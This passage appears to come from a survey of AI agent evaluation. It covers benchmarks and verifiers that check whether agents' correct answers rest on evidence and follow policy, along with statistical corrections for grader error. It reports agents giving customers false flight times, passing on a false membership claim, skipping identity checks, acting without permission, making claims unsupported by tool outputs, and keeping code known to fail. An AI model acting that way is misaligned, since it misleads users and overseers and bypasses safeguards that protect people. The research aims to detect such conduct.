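*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) tests whether agents that diagnose database faults have evidence for their answers. In one task, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table several steps earlier supplies the previous day's exchange rates. The accepted evidence is three linked tables. An agent that names the exchange-rate table after inspecting fewer than half of them gets credit for a correct answer, but the benchmark also labels it a lucky guess. Seven proprietary models found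 the right cause 48% of the time on average, and between 15% and 23% of each model's correct diagnoses lacked support.

### Corrupt success in customer service

Cao and colleagues looked for rule-breaking in τ-bench with a method they call Procedure-Aware Evaluation. An attempt counts as a success only if it reaches the right end state and also passes six yes-or-no checks:

- the agent's actions followed company policy
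- its statements about the policy were accurate
- it did what it said it had done
- it reported data from its tools accurately
- it respected the customer's stated wishes
- it answered the customer's questions

A single violation disqualifies the attempt. By this standard, 27% of GPT-5's recorded successes were corrupt, compared with 38–56% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 76–78% for Mistral Large 3, depending on whether the tasks were airline or retail. GPT-5 completed 58% of the retail tasks in all four trials, but only 24% when it also had to pass every check.

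In one airline case, the agent rebooked the customer on the right flight but told them it left at 5 PM instead of 11 PM. In another, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the account, saw a regular membership, and still described the customer as a Gold member when it passed the case to a human. Both attempts got full marks because the database was in the right state.

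These two cases are less about procedure than they appear. A customer who arrives six hours early has received a bad result, so a grader that passes the attempt has accepted faulty work. The 27–78% therefore includes both poor results and good results reached improperly.

GPT-5 judged all the attempts, including its own. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and confirmed 95% of them. But they couldn't find violations that GPT-5 had missed by reviewing only flagged cases, so the lower rate for GPT-5's own attempts calls for some caution.

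*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a Microsoft tool in which a language model extracts explicit rules from the agent's instructions and predicts a plan for the task. Model judges then compare the agent's trajectory with both. Of 58 τ²-bench trajectories in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation.

The most common violation was messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which made up 449 of the 723 recorded instances. It seems to have occurred in 128 of the 140 Claude trajectories. If so, only 12 lacked it, including the ten perfect-score trajectories with no violations. At most two of the 48 flagged trajectories would then lack it, so the 83% would be almost the same if AgentPex had checked only for this violation.

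AgentPex also flags more serious breaches. OpenAI's o4-mini skipped a required identity check seven times before changing an account. Claude's breach was minor: it told a customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense", and AgentPex marked it down because the instructions forbid subjective comments.

*BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, has more serious rules. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 runs but broke at least one rule in 254 of them. In 164 of those 254 runs, the agent lacked a necessary permission.

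| Source | What counts against a right result | Share of recorded successes |
|---|---|---|
| Tambi and colleagues, Grok 4.7 only | Figures appear in no tool output | 11% |
| Kwok and colleagues | Agent inspected less than half of the accepted evidence | 15–23% |
| *BABA-Bench* | Missing permission, missing evidence or a prohibited action | 28% |
| *EVIDENT*, Gemini CUA only | Answer not traceable to what the agent observed | 41% |
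| Cao and colleagues | Any of six checks fails | 27–78% |
| Sharma and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet only | Any departure from the extracted rules or predicted plan | 83% |

The tasks and models differ too, but much of the spread probably comes from how strictly each study defines a violation.

### The argument for counting them as failures

The case for withholding credit runs as follows:

1. People use benchmark scores to predict how an agent will do on new tasks.
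2. A success without support is a poor predictor of success on new tasks.
3. A rule that checks only the result cannot tell supported successes from unsupported ones.
4. Scores from such rules therefore overstate the ability that people care about.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that an outcome alone provides too little evidence for the broad inferences people usually draw from it. People do use most leaderboard scores this way. This is less true of someone who uses the grader to select finished work, such as a computer-checked proof, and doesn't care whether the agent could produce another.

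A rule that grades only the result cannot distinguish an answer supported by evidence from an identical one that isn't, but a benchmark designer can make correct but unsupported answers rarer. Guessing rarely works when a question has many possible answers, and recall is less useful when a question is about new or private data.

How much scores overstate ability depends mainly on whether unsupported successes carry over to new tasks. In the database study, excluding these successes lowers the average score from 48% to 40%, so counting them overstates ability by at most 8 points. If half of them would recur on similar new tasks, the overstatement would be 4 points. Excluding them does not change the order of the seven models. On τ-bench's retail tasks, however, Mistral led Kimi 68% to 61% under the official rules but trailed it 16% to 27% once the six checks applied.

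### Does unsupported success carry over?

A correct result without evidence might not deserve to count, because faulty reasoning can produce it. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) describes pupils who work out (−8) − (−5) by reasoning that 8 minus 5 is 3 and the answer is negative. This gives the correct answer, −3, but the same reasoning also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3.

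*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) recreates the same situation for language models. The model sees a small table with one decisive value missing, which it can look up with a single tool call. Each table has two hidden versions, and an answer given without looking is right in one and wrong in the other. In 64 cases, Qwen3-32B answered without support 21 times and was right in 11 of them. The design makes a nearly even split expected, so the experiment shows that unsupported successes can fail to carry over, but it doesn't measure how often they do. In a related test, Google's Gemma 4 looked up the value in all 512 attempts, so not every model answers without checking.

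Grok's Treasury answers are closer to real work. In about half of its 172 failures, the figures in its reply did not appear in anything it had read. Grok therefore had roughly 86 unsupported failures and four unsupported passes, a success rate of about 4%, compared with 28% for its other attempts. It often answered this way after a failed upload, so the lack of evidence may not fully explain the difference. Still, Grok's unsupported answers failed so often that one of the four passes would be a poor reason to trust it to answer without reading.

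In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) tested a related problem, in which the agent finds the answer ready-made. One model led another by 5.0 points when both had only the information the benchmark allows. When the correct answer was also available, the lead disappeared (−0.6 points). A benchmark whose answers are easy to find would therefore be a poor guide to which model is better at working them out.

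The database study gives more mixed evidence. All 75 unsupported diagnoses came from tasks with an explicit failure, such as an error message, while all 105 correct diagnoses of silent faults had enough support. When Kwok and colleagues withheld the logs and made the symptom description generic, both accuracy and lucky guessing fell, so the models had relied on a clue in the description. "Lucky" is a harsh word for this, since an engineer who saw an error naming a missing column would also suspect that column. The shortcut should work on new faults only when they come with such a message.

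A training experiment gives some further support for requiring evidence. After Kwok and colleagues trained a model with a reward for inspecting the evidence behind correct answers, the share of its correct diagnoses that were unsupported fell from 16% to 5%, and its accuracy rose from 29% to 37%. The reward also depended on correctness, so rewarding inspection may not explain all of the gain in accuracy.

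Other results suggest that reasoning with an error in it often still contains a valid argument for the correct answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 237 records of model reasoning and found 24 correct answers with an error in the reasoning. Only two of the 24 lacked a valid argument for the answer. In the other 22, the model had corrected the mistake or hadn't relied on it.

*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scored coding agents' runs on SWE-bench Verified for orderliness. GPT-4o ranked third of eight models for the quality of its successful runs but last for the share of tasks it solved. The rank correlation between the two measures across the eight models is only about 0.24. Eight models are too few to settle how the two are related, but an orderly process clearly doesn't guarantee a high success rate.

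None of these studies includes the most direct test, which would compare how often an agent's successes with and without supporting evidence recur on fresh versions of the same tasks. The evidence so far supports a limited version of the claim, that success without supporting evidence carries over poorly to new tasks that lack whatever made the guess or shortcut work.

The argument doesn't fit corrupt success nearly as well. An agent that skips an identity check can reach the right end state just as reliably next time. It should fail because the company asked for account changes only after an identity check, so the agent didn't do the job it was given. This reason doesn't depend on predicting the agent's future results, but it applies only to rules that are really part of the job.

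### The case for crediting the result

The case for counting a correct result without evidence is strongest when the user can check the result independently. Many users want only the result, and the right three names are just as useful to the shop manager if the agent guessed them. But the manager doesn't have the benchmark's answer key, and without evidence can't tell the right names from wrong ones.

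Good experts also skip steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes added amounts such as $248 and $259 itself instead of calling the required calculator. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this can seem desirable when the sum is right, and suggest that instructions distinguish binding rules from advice. Experts rely on memory too, and an accountant doesn't need to look up how many months are in a quarter. Recall is riskier when the fact may have changed, as the contents of an online course can.

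*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* is much stricter. It treats a pass as unearned if the agent skipped an available check on an important claim, even when that claim wasn't part of the graded answer. This rule would penalize careless agents, but also an expert who had good reason to be confident.

Requiring a prescribed procedure can penalise a valid new method. Sahoo and colleagues labelled 122 of 1,136 passing runs "Lucky Passes" because they scored poorly against a reference built from other successful runs. They classified 15 of the 122 as using a valid alternative approach. Another 41 were incomplete fixes that the tests missed, so their results were not correct. In the database benchmark, an agent that follows a single shortest route to the fault can fall below the evidence threshold on seven of the 64 tasks.

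This objection is strong against prescribing steps but weaker against requiring evidence. A grader can check whether the agent saw something that establishes its answer without specifying where the agent had to look. The difficulty is recognising evidence that the designer didn't expect.

### Which tasks should require support

A correct result should be enough when anyone can check the sum. A customer can add $248 and $259 in seconds, and a mistake would soon be noticed. Failing an agent for doing the addition without a calculator would mostly measure obedience to a minor instruction. A benchmark meant to measure that can report it as a separate score.

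A Treasury figure is also checkable in principle, but one of the answers is a single cell in a 766-page scanned volume, and few users would search for it. Requiring the agent to read the page and cite it adds little work for an honest agent and makes the answer far easier to check.

Whether an agent should fail for breaking a rule depends on whom the rule protects. An agent that changes an account without checking the customer's identity should fail even if it makes the right change, because the next person to ask may be an impostor. Breaking a rule against sending a message and a tool call together harms nobody, unless the software can't handle both at once.

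Evidence matters most when someone will act on a diagnosis without checking it. If an agent wrongly guesses that an exchange-rate table is distorting revenue figures, an engineer may damage a working table while the real fault continues, with no error message to reveal the mistake. A benchmark for such diagnoses should count a correct answer as a success only when evidence supports it. It should also report accuracy without this requirement, so that readers can see how many correct answers lacked enough evidence.

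## Verifiers that check evidence and reasoning steps

A benchmark that credits only supported answers needs a grader that can check for that support. An evidence checker compares the agent's answer with what the agent observed. A step checker examines the agent's steps in sequence to find where the attempt went wrong.

### From written proofs to logged actions

Step checking began with mathematics. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label each step of model-written solutions, then trained another model to predict the labels. When that model chose among many attempts at each problem, it picked a correct one for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a model trained only on whether final answers were right.

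The reasoning in a model's written solution doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. An agent's actions leave more reliable evidence. When an agent opens a sales report, the software around it logs the request and the page, regardless of what the agent later writes. A grader can check the agent's claims against that log.

An agent's log shows what it observed but not which observations it used. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from steps that merely influenced it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. An agent might also open a page that proves its answer but still answer from memory. Most evidence checkers therefore test only whether the agent observed enough to justify its answer. The survey found no benchmark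 that tests the complete chain of evidence and actions, though it collected works by following citations and may have missed some.

### Matching claims to screenshots

*EVIDENT* has 220 tasks on live websites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean. Each task has a short list of facts the agent must verify. For the data analytics course that an agent recommended without opening its page, the list has four items: the course covers data analytics, it suits beginners, it awards a certificate, and its title and provider appear on the site. The list doesn't prescribe an answer or a route, so the agent could recommend a different course. To test whether such lists were arbitrary, two annotators independently wrote new ones for 50 tasks, and a third found that they required the same evidence for 48 of the tasks.

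The grading takes three steps:

1. A model transcribes every screenshot, including icons and photographs, without judging the attempt.
2. A model splits the agent's answer into claims, then matches each claim and each item on the list with entries in the transcript.
3. A model decides whether those entries explicitly support the claims and the items. It may not fill gaps from general knowledge.

The agent that recommended the course had waited on the Coursera home page and then written a long, confident answer. A card on that page showed the course's title, so the transcript confirmed that the course existed. It contained nothing about beginners. The second step wrongly accepted the title as proof of what the course teaches, which is the sort of error the third step is there to correct. (Microsoft's Universal Verifier also guards against invented claims, by scoring a run with and without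 its screenshots.)

Each attempt gets three marks of 1 or 0: *s* for completing the task, *e* for observing the required evidence and *g* for making only supported claims. Averaged over all tasks, these give three nested rates:

- task success = average of *s*
- evidence success = average of *s* × *e*
- grounded success = average of *s* × *e* × *g*

The table combines the English and Korean tasks.

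| Agent | Task success | Evidence success | Grounded success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% | 70% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 47% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 50% | 35% |

Claude's 15-point lead over GPT-5.4 disappears when grading also considers the evidence. GPT-5.4 leads by 3 points on grounded success, but that is a difference of only seven tasks, too few to call a reversal. Claude's largest loss came from answering without seeing the required evidence, while Gemini more often saw the evidence and then made claims that went beyond it.

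The same rules can be applied by hand to the guess in the best-seller example, where the agent took three names from the shop's front page. Suppose the list requires the agent to see the sales ranking for January. The transcript contains all three names, so the second step finds a match for each. The third step rejects the matches because a product's place on the front page shows that the shop sells it, not how well it sold in January. The guess gets 1 for the task and 0 for the evidence. A test that only looked for the names in what the agent had seen would have passed the guess.

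On 126 attempts, the automatic verdicts agreed with human labels 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.86. Transcription accounts for much of this agreement. Agreement was 89–97% with transcripts, depending on the length of the attempt, but 58–72% when the same model received screenshots instead. Transcription can also lose evidence. In one case, a product photograph supported the agent's answer, but the transcript omitted the relevant detail, so the later steps could not confirm the answer. The developers also concede that their strict standard may give too little credit to answers that combine observation with reasonable common sense.

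Telling an agent to rely on evidence didn't solve the problem. When the developers instructed Gemini not to use its internal knowledge, the grounded share of its successes rose from 64% to 68% in English and from 56% to 70% in Korean. But it completed so many fewer tasks that grounded successes fell from 56% to 49% of all tasks in English and from 45% to 41% in Korean. Reporting only the grounded share of successes would have made the instruction look like an improvement.

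### Fixed rules that read the trajectory

Deterministic graders usually check a final answer or an end state, but they can also check how an agent got there. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) applies fixed rules to the log of what an agent searched for, opened and cited. Because these rules decide the verdict, the grading is still deterministic and doesn't require a person or a model.

Flynt tested the method on a simulated company with nine applications, such as Slack and Jira, 72 people and 22,530 events over 60 days. Because a program generated the events, Flynt knows the right answer to each question and who could read which record. The 96 questions are of three types:

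- Did something happen? An agent that answers "no" must have searched the places where a record would be.
- Could a certain employee have known something by a certain date? The agent must not rely on records that the employee couldn't open or that didn't exist yet.
- Would one event have happened without another? The agent must retrieve records of both, and a shared identifier, such as a ticket number, must link them.

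GroundEval gives each attempt one score for its answer and one for its trajectory. For questions about whether something happened, the answer counts for 30% and the trajectory for 70%. It then multiplies the combined score by (1 − *v*)², where *v* is the rate at which the agent's tool calls broke access or time limits. An agent with a violation rate of 25% loses 44% of its score.

In Flynt's main example, the question was whether anyone had created a certain company web page on 2 March. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered that nobody had. The page existed, but the agent had never opened it. The agent scored 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the trajectory, or 0.191 overall. Two model judges that received only the question and the written answer gave the answer 0.90 and 0.85.

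A simple comparison with the reference would have caught this failure, because the answer was wrong, though Flynt presents it as one that grading the final answer cannot detect. The agent also gave wrong answers in the other two worked examples. This example shows that plausible prose is poor evidence of a thorough search, but it doesn't show how a judge that could open the records would have done, because the judges had no access to the log.

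The best-seller guess is a better case for the method because its answer is right. A rule requiring the agent to open the Bestsellers report for January would fail the guess, with no need for a model to judge it. The rule would have to specify the dates, or an agent that ran the report for the whole year would also pass.

Fixed rules apply their author's assumptions consistently, whether or not those assumptions are sensible. One question in GroundEval was whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a design discussion between two colleagues. The reference answer is no, because her role has no access to meeting transcripts. The agent answered yes, partly because Patty had attended another meeting with both colleagues. That is weak evidence, but the rule is too strict. It treats knowledge as permission to read a file, so it excludes anything an employee hears in conversation.

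Flynt's overall results are also a reason for caution. On two of the three question types, the agent's average answer score was lower with the company's records than without them (0.36 against 0.49 for whether something happened, and 0.06 against 0.22 for cause and effect). Shallow searches may have misled the agent, but an agent that reads the records should normally beat one that guesses from the question. Some of the low scores may therefore come from faults in the questions or the rules. Flynt tested one model and reports no comparison with human graders.

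### One accepted path

Someone has to decide which records count as evidence. Kwok and colleagues found a way to do this automatically for database faults. They damage one object in a working database, then follow the recorded dependencies from that object to the visible symptom. The objects along the way form the accepted evidence path, which the agent never sees. A program compares the path with the objects that the agent opened:

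evidence recall = accepted objects opened / all accepted objects

evidence precision = accepted objects opened / all objects opened

In the exchange-rate task, an agent that opens all three accepted tables and names the faulty table has a recall of 1. Another agent names the same table after reading little more than the dashboard and a log. Its recall is one third, below the threshold of one half, so its diagnosis counts as a lucky guess.

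An agent could avoid that label by opening everything. If it opened 30 objects, including the three accepted ones, its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.1, but its diagnosis would still count as grounded because the label doesn't depend on precision. Kwok and colleagues therefore also report precision and a reasoning score, which is the share of the expected diagnostic steps that the agent performed and justified.

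These scores can help a developer see why an agent failed. In one case, GPT-5 identified the right type of fault but blamed the wrong table, and it had never opened an incident report that stated which link was empty. Agents also rarely looked at query plans, which show how a database carries out a request. No model opened one in more than 12% of its attempts.

Kwok and colleagues concede that the threshold can penalise a valid short route on seven of their 64 tasks. This flaw probably explains some, but not most, of the 75 diagnoses labelled as lucky guesses. Seven models tried each task twice, so these tasks account for 98 attempts. The flaw could explain all 75 lucky guesses only if the models had diagnosed at least 77% of those attempts correctly, compared with 48% overall, and had taken the short route nearly every time.

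*EVIDENT* reduces this problem by listing facts instead of pages. However, recognising a fact on an unexpected page requires a model, which reintroduces the errors and variation that fixed rules avoid.

### Running new tests

The checkers described so far rely on what the agent happened to observe. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, also run new tests on the files that the agent produced. Their system works as follows:

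1. A model rewrites the attempt as a network of claims, ending with the claim that the task is done.
2. A separate call derives the requirements for that final claim from the task description and basic information about the starting files. It doesn't see the agent's work, so the agent can't lower the standard by, say, redefining success as passing the tests it was given.
3. A critic looks for a situation that would meet every requirement but fail the task, or complete the task but break a requirement.
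4. Further calls choose a test for each requirement, run it and review the result.
5. An ordinary program combines the results into one of five verdicts, from "verified" down to "refuted". A test that crashes never counts in the agent's favour.

Sun and colleagues used their system to choose the best of five recorded attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. On 53 tasks, the five attempts had all passed or all failed, so the choice made no difference. On the other 36, it chose a passing attempt 30 times. A method that used the same model to score the written record of each attempt chose a passing one 24 times.

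The real advantage is probably smaller than six tasks. Several attempts can share the top verdict, and Sun and colleagues count the task as a success if any of the tied attempts passed. A user who has to submit just one would sometimes pick a failing attempt. The comparison method gives finer scores, so it presumably produces fewer ties.

The verifier also makes mistakes. In two of its six misses it verified a failing attempt, in two it refuted the only passing attempt, and in two it couldn't run the decisive tests. On a task to find the document ranked fifth in similarity to a query, the verifier checked the agent's answer against the agent's own incorrect ranking. On a video task, it rejected a passing program for importing `sys`, a standard part of Python, because the instructions named only three libraries. A stronger model avoided the first mistake but repeated the second.

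New tests can also reveal faults the benchmark missed. One task was to write a fast function that finds a matrix's dominant eigenvector, the direction the matrix stretches most, and its eigenvalue λ, the amount of stretching. For a two-by-two matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the agent's program used the vector (*b*, λ − *a*), which is correct in exact arithmetic. But when *a* was about −5.4 × 10²³, λ was so close to *a* that the computer stored them as the same number, so the second entry became zero and the vector no longer satisfied the task's equation.

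The verifier found this case after trying 4,083 arrays. The official tests checked correctness on just one random matrix of each size. Sun and colleagues call the program reward hacking. That seems a strong term for a rounding error, although the agent had seen a similar failure in its own testing and kept the code. The task did not exclude such matrices, though few users will encounter one.

### Locating the faulty step

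A developer can't tell where an attempt went wrong from a verdict on the final answer alone. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (Jeon, Yoo and Lee, 2026) presents GraphRail, which checks every reasoning step of agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A small model turns the question, the retrieved documents and each step into statements with a subject, a relation and an object. Fixed rules then compare the three sets.

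When the method is applied by hand to the guessed best-sellers, the question becomes "[unknown] – was a top-three seller in – January 2023". The front page gives "the shop – sells – Alder Backpack". The agent's step is "Alder Backpack – was a top-three seller in – January 2023". No document it opened fills in the unknown, so GraphRail labels the step "unsupported". If the agent had opened the January report and found a different product there, the label would be "conflict". If it had opened the report but not used it, the label would be "unused".

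GraphRail judges each step of a finished attempt only by the documents retrieved before it. If an agent asserts an answer and then looks it up, GraphRail marks the assertion as unsupported, even if the answer proves right. This is useful for finding where an agent made a claim before it had evidence, but it's harsh on an agent that guesses and then checks.

Jeon and colleagues studied how often one agent, Search-R1, reached right answers after flawed steps, using 500 questions from each of three sets. People reviewed the attempts with the help of labels suggested by a model.

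| Question set | Questions answered correctly | Correct answers with no flawed step | Correct answers with a claim based on no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 56% | 80% | 11% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 39% | 45% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | 11% | 56% | 31% |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, more than half of the correct answers followed a flawed step. The MuSiQue percentages rest on only about 56 correct answers.

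GraphRail is much less convincing as a detector of these flaws. On HotpotQA, its best version caught 96% of Search-R1's flawed attempts, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1-mini used as a judge. But 42% of the attempts GraphRail flagged were sound, compared with 17% for GPT-4.1-mini. If 55% of the attempts were flawed, as the human review found, GraphRail flagged about 453 of the 500, including about 190 of the 226 sound ones. Its balanced accuracy would then be about 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, compared with 71% for GPT-4.1-mini.

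Jeon and colleagues emphasise F6, a relative of F1 that treats recall as six times as important as precision:

F6 = 37 × precision × recall / (36 × precision + recall).

GraphRail had an F6 of 94% and GPT-4.1-mini 57%. But a program that flagged every attempt as flawed would have 55% precision and 100% recall, for an F6 of 98%. A high F6 is therefore very weak evidence here that a checker can tell sound attempts from flawed ones.

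False alarms may do less harm when the only consequence is another search. When Search-R1 received GraphRail's labels while it worked, its accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA rose from 39% to 46%. ReAct, another type of agent, improved on one question set and got worse on the other two.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, use a more forgiving definition of an error. They collected 2,790 attempts at research tasks and divided each into spans, stretches of work with a single aim such as a search or a comparison. Seven experts each spent over 300 hours reviewing possible errors that language models had flagged. A span counts as an error only if the agent commits to a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affects its answer. Failed searches, tentative ideas and mistakes that the agent later corrects don't count. Even so, 36.9% of the successful attempts contained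 an error.

Their checker, DRIFT, lists the agent's claims and notes where each one first appears and where the agent begins to rely on it. It then looks for support for each claim in the trajectory and traces which later spans depend on unsupported ones. In the best-seller example, the agent could look at the front page for ideas without harm, but it would make an error if it treated those ideas as the answer.

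Wang and colleagues tested DRIFT on 1,000 attempts with an average of 12 spans each. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, DRIFT achieved an F1 of 55% for finding faulty spans, compared with 22% for a plain prompt. It identified the first faulty span in only 24% of attempts, and in 12% of the harder ones, so a developer could not rely on it to show where a problem began. Every attempt in the test set contains at least one error, so the results don't show how often DRIFT would find fault with a sound attempt, a mistake that is GraphRail's main weakness.

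Counting faulty steps is also a poor way to score an attempt. Gaps in evidence were the most common type of error, but attempts with these gaps failed less often than attempts with some rarer errors, such as a missed check. A grader that deducted a point for every unsupported step would penalise many harmless ones.

### Revealing the steps

Diks and colleagues considered using fixed rules to grade intermediate steps in their spatial biology benchmark, but decided against it because specifying the steps could reveal the intended solution or steer the agent towards it.

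Requiring an agent to report intermediate results can give away the method it is supposed to choose. In one task, the agent has to find the parts of a lung tumour most closely related to its distant metastases, then identify the patterns of gene activity that set them apart. The agent should determine relatedness from inherited DNA edits that record which cells descend from which, but it could easily make the mistake of looking for tissue with similar gene activity instead. Requiring it to report the genetic distance between samples would reveal that it should use the DNA edits, which is the most important decision in the task.

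This objection applies only when the agent sees the requirement. Kwok and colleagues avoid it by hiding their accepted path, but as a result they sometimes reject good work. This is less of a problem for database faults, where dependencies limit the possible routes, than for open-ended science.

Diks and colleagues pass or fail each attempt on its final conclusion alone and measure progress separately with rubrics. The rubrics cover decisions that should matter on any plausible route, such as choosing the right biological comparison. Four model judges used them to score 792 attempts. The judges' scores agreed closely (average correlation 0.93) but correlated only weakly with whether an attempt passed (0.24), partly because only 47 attempts passed. A random passing attempt would have a higher rubric score than a random failing one 79% of the time.

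The rubric scores therefore help show how far a failed attempt got, though a high score does not replace a correct conclusion. An agent may make most of the right decisions but reach the wrong conclusion because it examines only one layer of the tumour.

### When checking is worth the cost

Careful verification can take far longer than the work it checks. Sun and colleagues' system takes tens of minutes to verify one Terminal-Bench attempt that took about three minutes and cost $0.02 to generate. When an agent could consult the verifier during its work, it solved 73 of 87 tasks instead of 63, but took roughly ten times as long. Sun and colleagues did not test how many tasks the agent would solve with the same extra computing budget but without the verifier.

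*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) makes that kind of comparison for question answering. Their system rewrites a model's solution as a series of steps, each with a justification. Model judges check the steps, and the system either certifies the answer or declines to give one. The table shows results for their strongest configuration on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (AIME 2025) and easier mathematics problems (MATH-500). The last two columns are calculated from the others, per 100 attempts.

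| Questions | First answers correct | Answers certified | Certified answers correct | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.3% | 35.0% | 87.6% | 26 | 39 |
| AIME 2025 | 48.9% | 21.1% | 94.7% | 29 | 50 |
| MATH-500 | 96.7% | 86.7% | 98.5% | 11 | 2 |

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If declining to answer is worth nothing, certification pays on GPQA when a wrong answer does more than about 0.65 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. On MATH-500, a wrong answer would have to do between five and six times as much harm, because the model was nearly always right to begin with. (Both figures ignore the cost of running the verifier, and the AIME results rest on only 19 certified answers.)

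A simpler method may work as well. Gupta and colleagues had the model answer each GPQA question eight times, which used about as many output tokens as verification, and accepted an answer only if enough of the eight agreed. Like the verifier, this method answered 35% of the questions, and 82.9% of those answers were correct. The verifier's accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5, so the experiment can't show which method is better.

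The system can also decline for reasons unrelated to the answer. In a diagnostic run with smaller models, 88 problems ran to completion, but in 52 of them the system failed to put the solution into the required format, so no judge saw it. A benchmark that counted those cases as rejected reasoning would be recording formatting failures as reasoning errors.

Unlike voting, verification produces a proof that someone can inspect. But outside model auditors accepted only 61–68% of the 105 certified GPQA proofs, although 88% of the answers were correct. The main auditor rejected 25 proofs whose answers were correct. Some of these rejections may be wrong, because the auditors saw a shortened version of each proof and no human expert checked their verdicts. Agreement among the auditors ranged from a kappa of 0.57 for one pair of proprietary models to about zero for pairs of open-weight models. Gupta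 and colleagues suggest translating some of the proofs into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. People would still have to confirm that each translation states the original problem.

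## Combining graders and correcting a score for their errors

Every grader makes mistakes, but researchers can still estimate an agent's true success rate if they know how often the grader passes failed attempts and fails successful ones. A cheap grader scores all the attempts, experts label a small sample of them, and researchers compare the two on that sample to estimate how far to adjust the cheap grader's overall score.

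### Working backwards from the recorded score

The earlier formula for a grader's expected pass rate, in which *x* is the fraction of attempts that truly succeed, can be rearranged as

recorded rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × *x*,

and solving for *x* gives

true rate = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges, and it works equally well for fixed rules.

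The official rules of the web benchmarks that Lù and colleagues studied had a sensitivity of 0.559. Assume a specificity of 0.954, which fits the rules' measured precision if about 30% of attempts succeed. A recorded score of 20% then becomes

(0.20 + 0.954 − 1) / (0.559 + 0.954 − 1) = 0.154 / 0.513 ≈ 0.30.

To check this, suppose 300 of 1,000 attempts succeed. The rules pass 168 of those 300 and wrongly pass 32 of the other 700, for a total of 200 passes, or 20% of all attempts.

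### What the correction adds in uncertainty

Dividing by 0.513 almost doubles any chance error in the recorded rate. The sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. Lee and colleagues combine the three sources of error in one formula:

variance = [*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *x*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *x*)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

Here *r* is the recorded rate on *n* attempts, *x* the corrected rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. Experts have labelled *m*₁ attempts as correct and *m*₀ as faulty. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

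Suppose the rules grade 500 attempts, and experts label another 150 and find 45 of them correct. The corrected score is 30% with a margin of 12.2 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 18% to 42%. The 150 expert labels alone would give 30% with a margin of only 7.3 points. The corrected score has a wider margin because the correction uses the expert labels only to measure the rules' errors, not as direct evidence of the success rate.

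Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses that evidence too. It takes the grader's rate on the unlabelled attempts and adds the gap between the experts and the grader on the labelled ones:

estimate = grader's rate on unlabelled attempts + (experts' rate − grader's rate on labelled attempts)

If the rules pass 20% of both sets and the experts pass 30% of the labelled one, the estimate is 20% + (30% − 20%) = 30%. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the experts' rate and gives the grader an adjustable weight λ:

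estimate = experts' rate + λ × (grader's rate on unlabelled attempts − grader's rate on labelled attempts)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the grader. PPI++ uses the λ that gives the smallest variance, so a poor grader has little effect on the estimate.

Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. The table shows the results of the published formulas for the example and for a more accurate grader, both with a true rate of 30%.

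| Estimate | Web rules (sensitivity 0.559, specificity 0.954) | Better grader (0.95 for both) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded score, uncorrected | 20% ± 3.5 | 32% ± 4.1 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 30% ± 12.2 | 30% ± 6.0 |
| Expert labels alone | 30% ± 7.3 | 30% ± 7.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 30% ± 7.2 | 30% ± 5.4 |
| PPI++ | 30% ± 6.3 | 30% ± 4.6 |

The uncorrected score has the smallest margin of error, but for the web rules it misses the true rate by ten points. With PPI++, the rules' 500 verdicts add as much precision as about 54 more expert labels would, and the better grader's verdicts add as much as about 226 would.

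Current judges aren't always accurate enough for the Rogan-Gladen correction to improve on using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, and none was accurate enough, even with an unlimited supply of verdicts. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

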